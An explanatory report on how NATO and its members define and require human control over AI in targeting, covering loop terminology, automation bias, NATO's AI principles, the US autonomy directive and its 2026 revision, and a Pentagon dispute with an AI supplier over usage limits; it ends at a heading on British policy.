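# Human control over military AI decisions in NATO, and the pressure to automate

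## What does it mean to have a human in the decision loop?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its members use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone footage, merge reports from different sensors into one map, rank possible targets, and steer some weapons through the last seconds of flight. They also hold that people must stay responsible for decisions to use force, which officials often sum up as a promise to keep a "human in the loop".

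Having a human in the decision loop can mean that an officer must authorize a weapon to fire, or that the weapon will fire unless an officer stops it. It can also mean that a person approves every strike but sees only the targets that software has found, ranked and presented. For an alliance, these differences create a planning problem as well as an ethical one. NATO C2COE's *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), a project note from the alliance's command-and-control centre in Utrecht, argues for a shared vocabulary. Member states will adopt AI in different ways and may run their systems side by side in one operation, so commanders need a common standard for describing what the operator does and what the machine does.

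### The targeting cycle and the OODA loop

The targeting cycle, or kill chain, covers the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes the cycle at two scales. At headquarters it has six phases. The commander sets objectives within limits that the alliance's governments have approved; staff develop possible targets and check that an attack would be lawful; planners match targets with weapons and estimate the harm to civilians; the commander approves a prioritised list; subordinate commands plan and carry out the missions; and analysts assess the effect. Once approved, the list counts as a formal order to engage the targets on it.

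Many targets appear too late for that process, or nobody expected them. For these, units use a faster sequence of seven steps, which normally deals with targets in the current 24-hour period:

1. Find: sensors or intelligence reports turn up a possible target, and staff judge whether it deserves more attention.
2. Fix: staff identify the target, establish its position and work out how much time they have to strike it.
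3. Track: sensors follow the target, so that staff can keep the identification current and watch for civilians nearby.
4. Target: staff check the rules of engagement (the orders that state when and against what a force may use its weapons), estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain final approval.
5. Engage: the force attacks and keeps watching the area.
6. Exploit: units use any opportunity that the strike has opened.
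7. Assess: analysts judge whether the strike worked and whether a second one is necessary.

American forces use a six-step version that omits "exploit". It is colloquially called the "kill chain", according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial reference page on countering drones.

Final approval comes in the fourth step, but by then other people have already settled much of what the approving officer may authorize. A NATO commander with the authority to approve strikes may delegate it, depending on the kind of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage. For targets that may disappear within minutes, headquarters draws up a table in advance that sets who may approve an attack and how much collateral damage they may accept.

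Military writers also use a more general model of decisions, the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, proposed in the 1970s that each side in a conflict repeatedly observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts. A side that completes this cycle faster can act before its opponent has understood the last change. This is one reason armed forces want automation, although critics question speed as a goal in itself.

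### In, on and out of the loop

The usual three categories of human involvement appear in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the system cannot carry out a given step, such as an attack, until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or supervising it at the time.

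Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the supervisor had no real chance to intervene. This qualification matters more as systems get faster. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported autonomous weapons, wanted them to have a human override and wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were a mere rubber stamp. Both Human Rights Watch and Thurnher saw that a person's presence does not amount to meaningful human control, which requires that the person's part in a decision be informed, timely and able to change the outcome.

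Not everyone uses the terms this way. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-accredited air power centre in Germany, Cowen and Williams (2021) describe a human in the loop as a user with complete control to start or stop the automation, and a human on the loop as one who controls only the planning. By these definitions, an operator who can halt a system that is already firing may count as in the loop, while most other writers would describe that operator as on the loop.

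The glossary of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines three relevant categories without using the word "loop". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but is designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

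Supervised weapons are thus a kind of autonomous weapon in the American scheme. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) noted this about an earlier edition of the directive. An American official who speaks of an "autonomous weapon" may therefore mean one with a person on the loop or one with nobody watching. The term "semi-autonomous" does not correspond exactly to "in the loop" either. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track, identify and prioritise targets and even to time its own shot, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets it engages, so a person may be in the loop when the target is chosen but not when the weapon fires.

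That example shows why each label belongs to a step in the targeting cycle. Calling a whole system "in the loop" doesn't specify which steps a person approves. The hardware doesn't determine the label either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 after the White House had ordered a review of the directive, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed the drone as able to fly an entire mission with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether to engage once the drone has identified a possible target. If both accounts are right, the same drone can work in either mode, and the user's policy determines which.

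### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it responds to what its sensors process, while other weapons respond to human input. The person who activates it may so not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in its coverage of the UN weapons talks in November 2026. A drone whose pilot chooses the target and fires by remote control is therefore not autonomous, however advanced it is. An autonomous weapon also does not have to use AI. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that could detect and destroy enemy radars, as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

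A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets or plans, but leaves the formal decision to a person. It may have no connection to a weapon. Avengers, a Ukrainian platform, is a large example. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, it can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera feeds, while people validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. At most, that is about one detection every 50 seconds, day and night. The figure doesn't count strikes or human reviews, but it gives an idea of how much an analyst depends on what the software has already done.

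The analyst is in the loop for the strike, but nobody approves each act of searching, and the search determines which targets the analyst can approve. If the software misses a tank, the analyst never sees it on the screen. If it classifies a civilian lorry as a missile launcher, the analyst sees the lorry labelled as a launcher, perhaps with a confidence score and a place near the top of a list. If the analyst then checks that label only against images the same software selected, the check is not independent of the software. The analyst can refuse the proposal, and may catch the mistake with other sources and enough time, but formal authority over the strike does not ensure that the search was accurate.

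Rules for autonomous weapons do not easily cover this problem, because they usually depend on whether the weapon selects its own target, and here a person does. Just Security notes that AI already automates or advises on parts of the kill chain before anyone aims a weapon, and that software agents that would plan and carry out chains of actions do not fit clearly into the American categories.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

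A decision-support system's influence on the outcome depends on how much people trust it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Cowen and Williams treat it as another name for complacency and describe users who trust the automated result and disregard information that contradicts it. They list long quiet periods, monotony, fatigue and boredom among the causes, and add that people tend to supervise machines in whatever way takes the least mental effort.

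Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite other available information that should have prompted doubt. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, despite visible signs of a problem.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. An officer who has seen the software make one mistake may ignore its later advice and make worse decisions as a result.

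Both definitions compare reliance with accuracy, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove bias. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and is right about 90. An officer who accepts everything makes 10 errors. A suspicious officer who rejects 30 at random will, on average, reject 27 good proposals and accept 7 bad ones, making 34 errors. The second officer looks more independent but performs worse by this count. The count may be the wrong measure, though, since a wrongly accepted target may mean dead civilians and a wrongly rejected one may mean only a lost opportunity. Oversight needs an officer who can tell the 10 bad proposals from the 90 good ones, and a record of approvals and refusals alone cannot show whether the officer did so.

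### Twelve drones in 90 seconds

Suppose the radar at an air base picks up twelve drones that will arrive in 90 seconds. Assume also that the defence system needs 10 seconds to track and classify them, and that interceptors must launch at least 20 seconds before the drones arrive. That leaves 60 seconds in which to fire. The base has enough interceptors for all twelve.

| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
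|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds 0 to 10 | The system tracks the drones and classifies them as hostile | The same | The same |
| Seconds 10 to 70 | The system proposes shots; the operator approves or refuses them | The system fires in its own order; the operator watches and can stop it | The system fires; nobody supervises |
| If the person does nothing | No shot is fired, and the drones arrive at second 90 | The system fires at all twelve | The system fires at all twelve; it gives nobody a part to play |

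An operator in the loop who has one minute to judge twelve drones one at a time gets five seconds for each. The designers could instead let the operator approve all twelve classifications with a single press, which gives a full minute for one decision. A person would still be in the loop, but approving the group would also approve any wrong classification in it.

An operator on the loop has less time to veto the first shots than the later ones. If the system launches its first interceptor at second 12 and another every five seconds, the operator has two seconds to stop the first shot and 57 seconds to stop the last. The operator can hardly supervise the response to the first drone, and can supervise later shots only if they can follow events at all while the system keeps firing.

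The main practical difference between the two modes is what happens when the operator does nothing. An operator may fail to act because they are on the telephone, cannot make sense of the screen, or hesitate. Suppose that one of the twelve objects is a friendly drone on its way home. If an operator in the loop freezes, the friendly drone survives, but eleven hostile ones reach the base. With an operator on the loop, the interceptors would protect the base but destroy the friendly drone. Whoever chooses the mode is therefore also choosing which of these mistakes will happen when the operator fails to act.

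Cowen and Williams call the two approaches management by consent and management by exception. They favour consent, because it requires the operator to stay engaged and so counters automation bias, except when there is almost no time to react. The Cipher Brief supports that exception with the example of Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that in a mass attack, requiring someone to approve every shot could lead to more civilian and military deaths than using a supervised system that fires within fractions of a second. This argument rests on timing, and the article gives no casualty figures to support it. It is persuasive for small unmanned aircraft over a base, where a mistaken shot may destroy only a drone, but much weaker if one of the objects on the radar could be an airliner.

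Whether a weapon needs an operator's approval to fire, or fires unless the operator vetoes it, also determines what happens when an enemy jams the link between them. A weapon that needs approval stops firing, while one that needs only the absence of a veto continues with nobody able to stop it, unless its engineers have programmed it to cease fire when the link fails.

Requiring the operator's consent does not remove automation bias. If the flight schedule on the operator's desk shows a friendly drone due at that minute, but the operator approves all twelve shots because the screen marks every object as hostile, that is an error of commission. Ignoring a sentry who reports hearing a thirteenth drone, because the screen shows only twelve, would be an error of omission.

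### Two cases that blur the labels

Some missiles search for their target only after launch. A pilot fires toward an area where a hostile ship was last seen, and the missile's seeker, the sensor that guides it, switches on near the end of the flight and homes in on what it finds. The pilot is in the loop for the launch, but nobody approves the specific ship the seeker homes in on, and without a data link to the aircraft, nobody can call the missile off.

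The Department of Defense counts such a missile as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are those the operator selected. The classification therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile and what else is in the area. A missile fired at a lone warship in an empty stretch of sea attacks the target the pilot chose, but if the pilot relies on an old report and fires into a busy strait, the missile may in effect select the target itself.

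Groups of targets make the boundary harder to draw. Under the American definition, an operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not "any tank of this model". Just Security describes a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search area could grow to more than 300 square kilometres, and other vehicles may be in it. The commander selected the formation, but the drones, not the commander, would have to identify which vehicles had belonged to it.

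The second case is an air defence system that a commander puts into automatic mode. The crew has been approving each shot, but the commander expects a salvo too large for that and sets conditions for automatic fire (a sector of sky, a range of speeds and heights). The system then fires at whatever meets those conditions, and the crew can only stop it. Patriot, the American ground-based air defence system, and Aegis, its naval counterpart, both have automatic modes, and crews of both have shot down aircraft they should not have fired on.

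The commander could be described as in the loop, since no shot would leave the launcher without that order, and the crew as on the loop, since nobody approves the individual shots. Both descriptions are correct because the first refers to approving the mode and the second to supervising the firing. The Department of Defense classifies weapons by how the firing is controlled, so a system in this state is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if the crew can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

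Automatic mode is only partly comparable to established military practice, although its defenders can point out that armed forces have always approved attacks in advance and that NATO lets commanders delegate the authority to engage. A commander who delegates to a junior officer passes the decision to another person, who will look at the target and may notice something the commander did not foresee. In automatic mode, the conditions set in the advance order have to substitute for that officer's judgment. How well they can do so depends on how narrow they are and how long they stay in force. A second look would catch little during ten minutes of automatic fire against fast rockets in airspace closed to other traffic. If the crew leaves the same mode on for a week beside a civilian air corridor, the original order covers aircraft and circumstances that the commander could not have had in mind.

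## What does NATO require?

In NATO's two AI strategies, from 2021 and 2024, the allies committed themselves to "clear human responsibility" and "appropriate human-machine interaction". The strategies' public summaries do not require a person to approve each attack, and neither contains the phrase "human in the loop". NATO's targeting doctrine comes closer to an approval rule, because it gives commanders the authority to approve targets. However, its procedures do not cover self-defence or close combat, so they leave out many situations in which a crew has only seconds to act.

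### The six Principles of Responsible Use

Defence ministers agreed to the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, according to NATO (2021). The full document was not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out the following month, and outsiders had only a summary to work from. In that summary, NATO and its members promise that the AI they develop or consider deploying will follow six principles throughout its life:

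- Lawfulness: they will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law where these apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: they will apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability".
- Explainability and traceability: applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with procedures for reviewing and validating them.
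- Reliability: each application will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and members will test its safety, security and robustness within those uses.
- Governability: applications will allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for steps such as "disengagement or deactivation" when a system behaves in an unintended way.
- Bias mitigation: members will try to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

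NATO's responsibility principle makes someone answerable for an attack but does not specify when that person must make a decision. For example, a commander might put an air defence system into automatic mode at dusk and go to bed. If the orders make that commander responsible for every shot until morning, human responsibility is clear, even though nobody approved or watched any of them.

Governability also requires a way to switch the system off. A system with a human on the loop can meet this condition if the operator has time to use the switch. A system with a human out of the loop might also meet it if engineers have built in a check that shuts it down after a fault, since NATO does not specify that a person must deactivate it. The term "interaction" is broader still and could mean approving each shot, watching a screen, or entering a search area before launch.

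There is a good case for such loose wording because the principles cover every type of AI application, from a program that schedules engine repairs to one that guides an interceptor. Requiring a person to approve each action would be pointless for engine repairs and could disable a defence against rockets. The principles also leave existing legal obligations intact, so even an attack by a governable weapon can be unlawful. NATO calls the principles a baseline, and some members already had their own.

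The summary does not assign anyone to decide what is appropriate. One ally could require approval for each interceptor fired at the twelve drones in the earlier example, while its neighbour lets the system fire by itself, and both could report that they follow the principles. A commander with both systems in one sector could not tell from those reports which system fires when its operator does nothing.

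The principles would rule out a weapon that kept firing after a fault and couldn't be stopped, because it would fail the governability test. The reliability principle may restrict automation more than either passage about people, because it limits a system to the uses its developers have defined and tested. If engineers have tested automatic fire only in airspace closed to other traffic, a crew that leaves it on beside a civilian air corridor has gone outside the tested use, even if someone is watching the screen closely.

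### The 2024 revision

NATO (2024) released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, during the Washington summit. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that NATO again made only a summary public, with few details, and identifies generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code) as a new top priority.

The allies kept all six principles, and much of what they added concerns the pace of adoption. In NATO's summary, they call it vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". They come closest to discussing human control when they list "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that merit attention, along with AI's energy consumption and a possible shortage of public data for training models.

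The revision is more specific about adopting AI than about keeping it under human control. Members are to take "measurable steps" to integrate AI into their forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, which the alliance uses to set each member's targets for troops and equipment. The summary includes no corresponding measure of human involvement.

That gap matters because the revision also aims for a network of test centres that can determine whether an application complies with the principles. To test for "appropriate human-machine interaction", an engineer needs a criterion, such as the number of seconds an operator has for each target or the share of planted errors that operators catch. The allies also plan to produce standards, assessment templates and review processes, which could supply such criteria. Until they do, two test centres could each test the same system correctly and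 still disagree about whether it passes.

NATO continued to stress pace in 2026. On 8 July, in the month of the Ankara summit, it updated *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), an overview of its work. The overview begins by observing that AI, drones and autonomous systems are reshaping how conflicts are fought, and concludes that the alliance must remain "on the cutting edge of innovation".

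### The Data and AI Review Board

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has the task of turning the principles into practice, under a mandate that NATO (2022) summarised in October 2022. Each NATO member nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, the private sector or civil society. The board writes toolkits, collects good practice and is responsible for developing a certification standard for responsible AI, but its listed tasks do not include approving or rejecting weapons. Work on the standard began on 7 February 2023, according to the NATO Library.

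The mandate calls for a "process standard", which sets out how an organisation should build, document and check a system. A performance standard would specify a result, such as requiring operators to catch nine out of ten planted errors. A development team could follow every step of a process standard and still deliver a system whose operators approve whatever appears on the screen, unless one of the steps tests for that.

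Whether compliance is mandatory depends on who runs the system. NATO's own bodies (the NATO Enterprise) must ensure compliance with the standard once the board has issued it, and the leaders of their AI projects must periodically assess their own work against the principles. National governments may use the board's tools "on a voluntary basis". The mandatory rules therefore cover software at a NATO headquarters, such as the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform that the alliance has bought, but not a missile battery or an armed drone that belongs to a member state. Member states own almost all of the alliance's weapons.

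Under its mandate, the board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". This is reasonable for a body that can only advise, since governments would ignore toolkits they found too burdensome. But it makes some safeguards harder to justify. A minimum review time for each target, for example, would deliberately slow operations, and anyone proposing it to the board would have to show that the delay was necessary.

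### Strategies, standards and doctrine

NATO has no majority voting, so every member government must consent to a strategy, and getting that consent often requires vague wording. A government's commitments depend on the kind of document it agrees to.

| | Purpose | Who agrees to it | What a government that disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | States common aims and political commitments | Ministers or heads of government, by consensus | Block it, or insist on softer wording |
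| Standard | Sets common procedures, terms or technical requirements so that forces can work together | National representatives on a NATO board; each government then decides whether to adopt it | Decline to adopt it, or record reservations |
| Doctrine | Guides commanders in planning and running operations | The same kind of board, because NATO issues its joint doctrine as standards | Follow its own doctrine on the points it has reserved |
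| Rules of engagement | Limit the use of force in a particular operation | The North Atlantic Council, on which every member sits | Withhold consent, or hold its own troops to stricter limits |

The allied targeting doctrine belongs to two of these rows. National representatives approved it in the Military Committee Joint Standardization Board, and a standardization agreement records which nations will use it, but NATO describes its contents as guidance for commanders and their staffs. In June 2026, a standards catalogue still listed the November 2021 edition as current.

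Members treat that guidance differently. The UK Ministry of Defence uses NATO doctrine instead of its own where it can, and otherwise keeps British doctrine compatible. The United States attached ten reservations to the targeting doctrine. In one, it noted that American personnel are instructed to use national doctrine where the two diverge. Allies also differ on who must review a target. In another reservation, the United States declined to have a gender adviser review targets before validation and said that intelligence, operations and legal staff would do the reviewing.

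One American reservation to the allied text could change how officers respond to software. Under that text, an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed not to be contributing to military action if there is doubt. The United States denies that the law contains this presumption, and argues that it might require more certainty than combat allows.

Suppose that recognition software labels a lorry as a missile launcher with 60 per cent confidence, and that staff have no other evidence. An officer who follows the allied text must presume that the lorry is civilian while the doubt remains. An American officer does not start from that presumption, but must still conclude that the lorry is a military objective before approving an attack. Two officers in the same headquarters could therefore reach different decisions from the same evidence, with a human in the loop in both cases.

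### Approval under the targeting doctrine

NATO's doctrine relies on people with specified powers, and mentions neither AI nor a "human in the loop" in its definitions or its account of the six-phase targeting cycle. The North Atlantic Council approves target sets, which are broad groups of related targets. A validation board then checks that each proposed target fits the task force commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement. The commander chairs this board or delegates the chair to a staff branch, and approves the prioritised list after the board's checks.

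The doctrine supports a reasonable argument that NATO already requires human approval. It defines "target engagement authority" as authority granted to a commander to approve an engagement, and a computer program cannot hold a command. It also requires a legal assessment before any engagement, covering military necessity, the distinction between military and civilian objects, proportionality and precautions. The doctrine was plainly written for people to make these judgments.

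Approving a target is different from approving each attack on it. Under the doctrine, commanders can plan action against "on-call" targets without setting a time, so the situation may have changed by the time of the attack. However, units normally carry out these attacks through the faster process, which has its own approval step. NATO's definition of a target also includes areas and groups of people, so one approval can cover more than a single vehicle or building. According to the doctrine, commanders may have to accept more risk for time-sensitive targets.

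The doctrine also does not require a person to identify the target by eye. "Positive identification" means reasonable certainty that something is a valid military objective, and it may come from visual recognition, electronic sensors, friend-or-foe systems or biometric devices. The doctrine leaves open whether software may draw the conclusion from those inputs. A commander could therefore rely on an AI classifier and still meet the definition, provided the result was reliable enough to give reasonable certainty.

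Some existing checks would help catch errors by such a classifier. Intelligence staff must assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, and operations staff must check that the sources are accurate and credible. Software that proposes a target is one of those sources. Without any new AI rule, an officer on the validation board could ask how often it mistakes lorries for launchers in that terrain, and could refuse to validate the target without an answer. But the definitions of these checks set no minimum time, and a board that has to validate hundreds of proposals in a morning may not ask.

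These procedures apply only when there is time to use them. The doctrine excludes close combat and does not limit the use of necessary and proportionate force in self-defence. It also recognises "combat engagement", an attack outside self-defence that is too urgent for either the deliberate or the faster targeting process. The crew facing twelve drones in 90 seconds would probably be acting in self-defence, so the doctrine would not determine whether a person must approve each interceptor.

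The crew would still be subject to the law of armed conflict. Belgium recorded a reservation on this point because it thought a diagram in the doctrine gave that law too little place in situations of self-defence. Belgium holds that the law continues to apply there. An automatic air defence system can therefore fall outside NATO's approval procedure while the commander who switched it on remains legally accountable for its use.

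### What binds a national force under NATO command

A government that assigns troops to a NATO commander lets that commander direct them in an operation but keeps ultimate command. Under the targeting doctrine, their attacks must comply with international law, the target sets and rules of engagement the Council approved, and the laws of both the host country and the countries that sent the troops. Governments may add national caveats, which restrict how, where or against whom a NATO commander may use their forces.

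A NATO member may place extra conditions on its own forces, but it may not relax the alliance's rules for them. Suppose a NATO headquarters approves an attack on a mobile missile launcher and assigns it to an allied squadron whose best weapon is a missile that searches for its target after launch. If the squadron's government requires a pilot to confirm the target at the moment of attack, the squadron must use another weapon or turn down the mission, and the headquarters can ask a different ally. If the Council's rules for that operation required approval of each attack, the squadron would need that approval even if its government's policy were more permissive.

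National control extends beyond refusing missions. Targets classed as "sensitive" need review at NATO's strategic level, by national authorities, or both. Earlier doctrine also referred to a "red card holder", a national representative who could refuse a mission on a government's behalf. The 2021 edition dropped that term but still subjects targeting to the laws of the countries that contribute troops.

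Members keep even more control in cyberspace. They control their national cyber capabilities throughout a NATO operation, and NATO may have no authority over their offensive cyber operations. A member must give allied staff enough information for a legal review, but the staff may still know little about how the member develops and attacks its targets. If the member used AI to choose those targets, NATO might not know how much a person had contributed to the choice.

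For a crew on duty, the rules of engagement and national orders matter more than the six principles. Those rules and orders could require a person to approve every shot, or permit automatic fire in a given sector for ten minutes. Armed forces usually keep them secret so that an enemy cannot exploit them. NATO's public AI texts contain no approval rule, so they do not guarantee that a person must approve each shot. Individual operations may still have such a rule, but outsiders often cannot check.

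### What officials say

NATO's leaders have linked AI to competition with rivals since the first strategy. On 20 October 2021, the day before ministers met to agree it, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg spoke of "authoritarian regimes racing to develop new technologies", in remarks that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quoted. His successor, Mark Rutte, told an audience in Washington in June 2026 that allies still needed fighter jets and tanks but also had to include "the latest technologies, starting with AI", according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte*. He was talking about defence production and innovation, not about who should approve an attack.

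Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the alliance's transformation command, has gone further and warned that adopting AI too slowly would lose a war. He is arguing for adoption, which can reduce human control but does not have to. Software that merges sensor reports in seconds may give an officer more time to examine a target, but the officer gets no extra time if the headquarters uses the time saved to process more targets.

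In the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, a plan for defending the members closest to Russia, officials propose letting AI fly the drones while keeping a human in the loop to select targets. That is a firmer commitment than "appropriate human-machine interaction" because it specifies which decision people keep.

How much it guarantees depends on what counts as choosing. As with the scattered tanks, an operator who authorises attacks on a group of vehicles leaves software to decide which ones belong to it. Software may still have to identify the target even when the operator chooses a single vehicle. If jamming cuts the drone's link and the drone then loses sight of the vehicle behind a barn, its software has to determine whether the one that emerges is the same. To keep the choice with the operator, the drone would have to hold its fire whenever the match was uncertain, and the plan's commanders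 would have to accept that some enemy vehicles will get away.

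## How do the allies' own rules differ?

NATO leaves each member to decide what human involvement is appropriate. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands all say that people must stay responsible for the use of force, but none of their published policies requires a person to approve every attack. The four countries differ mainly on what people must do before a crew switches a weapon on and how much a machine may decide before a government calls it fully autonomous.

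### The American directive

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012 and was reissued on 25 January 2023. Its central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such judgment includes more than approving a shot, since a commander also exercises it by switching on automatic fire.

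The US Department of Defense has never specified what level of human judgment is appropriate. According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

Even an American officer has misread the directive. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human to authorize each engagement at some point in the decision cycle. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, called him "simply wrong". The directive's 2023 edition did not add such a requirement, and an official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme, described that edition as "a clarification, not a major change".

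The directive sets conditions on design, testing and training instead of an approval rule. For example, a weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing.

Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the project needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon reaches the troops, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The 2023 edition created a working group to support these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz,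 a Pentagon policy official at the time, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group assembles the paperwork and the senior reviewers still decide. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

The reviews apply only to autonomous weapons outside specific exemptions, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). In outline, these systems need no senior review:

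- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. If they are on an unmanned platform, they must not pick new targets after losing contact with the operator.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select objects and not people.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, again by firing only at objects.
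- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against objects.

The second exemption lifts the extra scrutiny in situations where a person would have the least time to think. This is defensible because such a weapon fires at incoming objects near its own base while somebody watches. The directive does not ban a drone that hunts vehicles without supervision, but it would require both reviews. In Just Security's reading, the United States does not currently authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the department has not said so directly.

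The directive's definition of a weapon leaves a larger gap. Decision-support software does not trigger the senior review, no matter how little its user can check. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself be treated as a weapon system.

### Washington's revision in 2026

President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, 90 days to issue the update and required annual reviews after that. The revision was still pending in late July. It is uncertain whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the January 2023 text is the latest confirmed edition.

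The memorandum favours faster adoption. It calls for an update that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" and fits a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. It mentions human oversight only to criticise competitors for neglecting it. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, and a system with a human on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum does not repeal the rule on human judgment, and a new edition could keep that rule word for word.

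The Pentagon revised American targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a human initiates them. It says the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

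A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This can be consistent with the doctrine, which describes what might happen later rather than current practice. But the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical. It also cannot cover every automated weapon, because Patriot and Aegis have modes that fire without a person approving each engagement, whether or not their software is called AI.

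On 30 September, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to establish a path to a dedicated command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A day later, the Army's guidance called for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. A new command would not by itself change who approves an attack, but its officers would have good reason to ask for wider permissions.

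### When a supplier sets the limit

AI companies can restrict military use through their contracts, and in February 2026 this led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep terms that barred using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) described "a very public conflict" over where to draw the lines. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

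The department can argue that an elected government, acting through its chain of command, should decide how its forces fight within the law, and that soldiers cannot depend on a tool whose seller might withdraw it. The company can argue that a developer knows how its model fails and may refuse to sell it for work it cannot do reliably. These arguments are partly about different things. Commanders can plan around a restriction that both sides sign before delivery, but a seller who can switch software off during an operation endangers the people relying on it.

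The June memorandum deals most clearly with that second danger. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of at most a year. A supplier would presumably need approval before updating a deployed model to refuse more targeting requests. It is less clear whether a restriction that both sides have agreed to counts as a power to prevent use, and much of the argument in February was about that question.

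One supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard because the department can buy elsewhere. In May it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Allies have fewer alternatives, and the memorandum protects only American users. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Britain's reliance on American technology has raised "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster.

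### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

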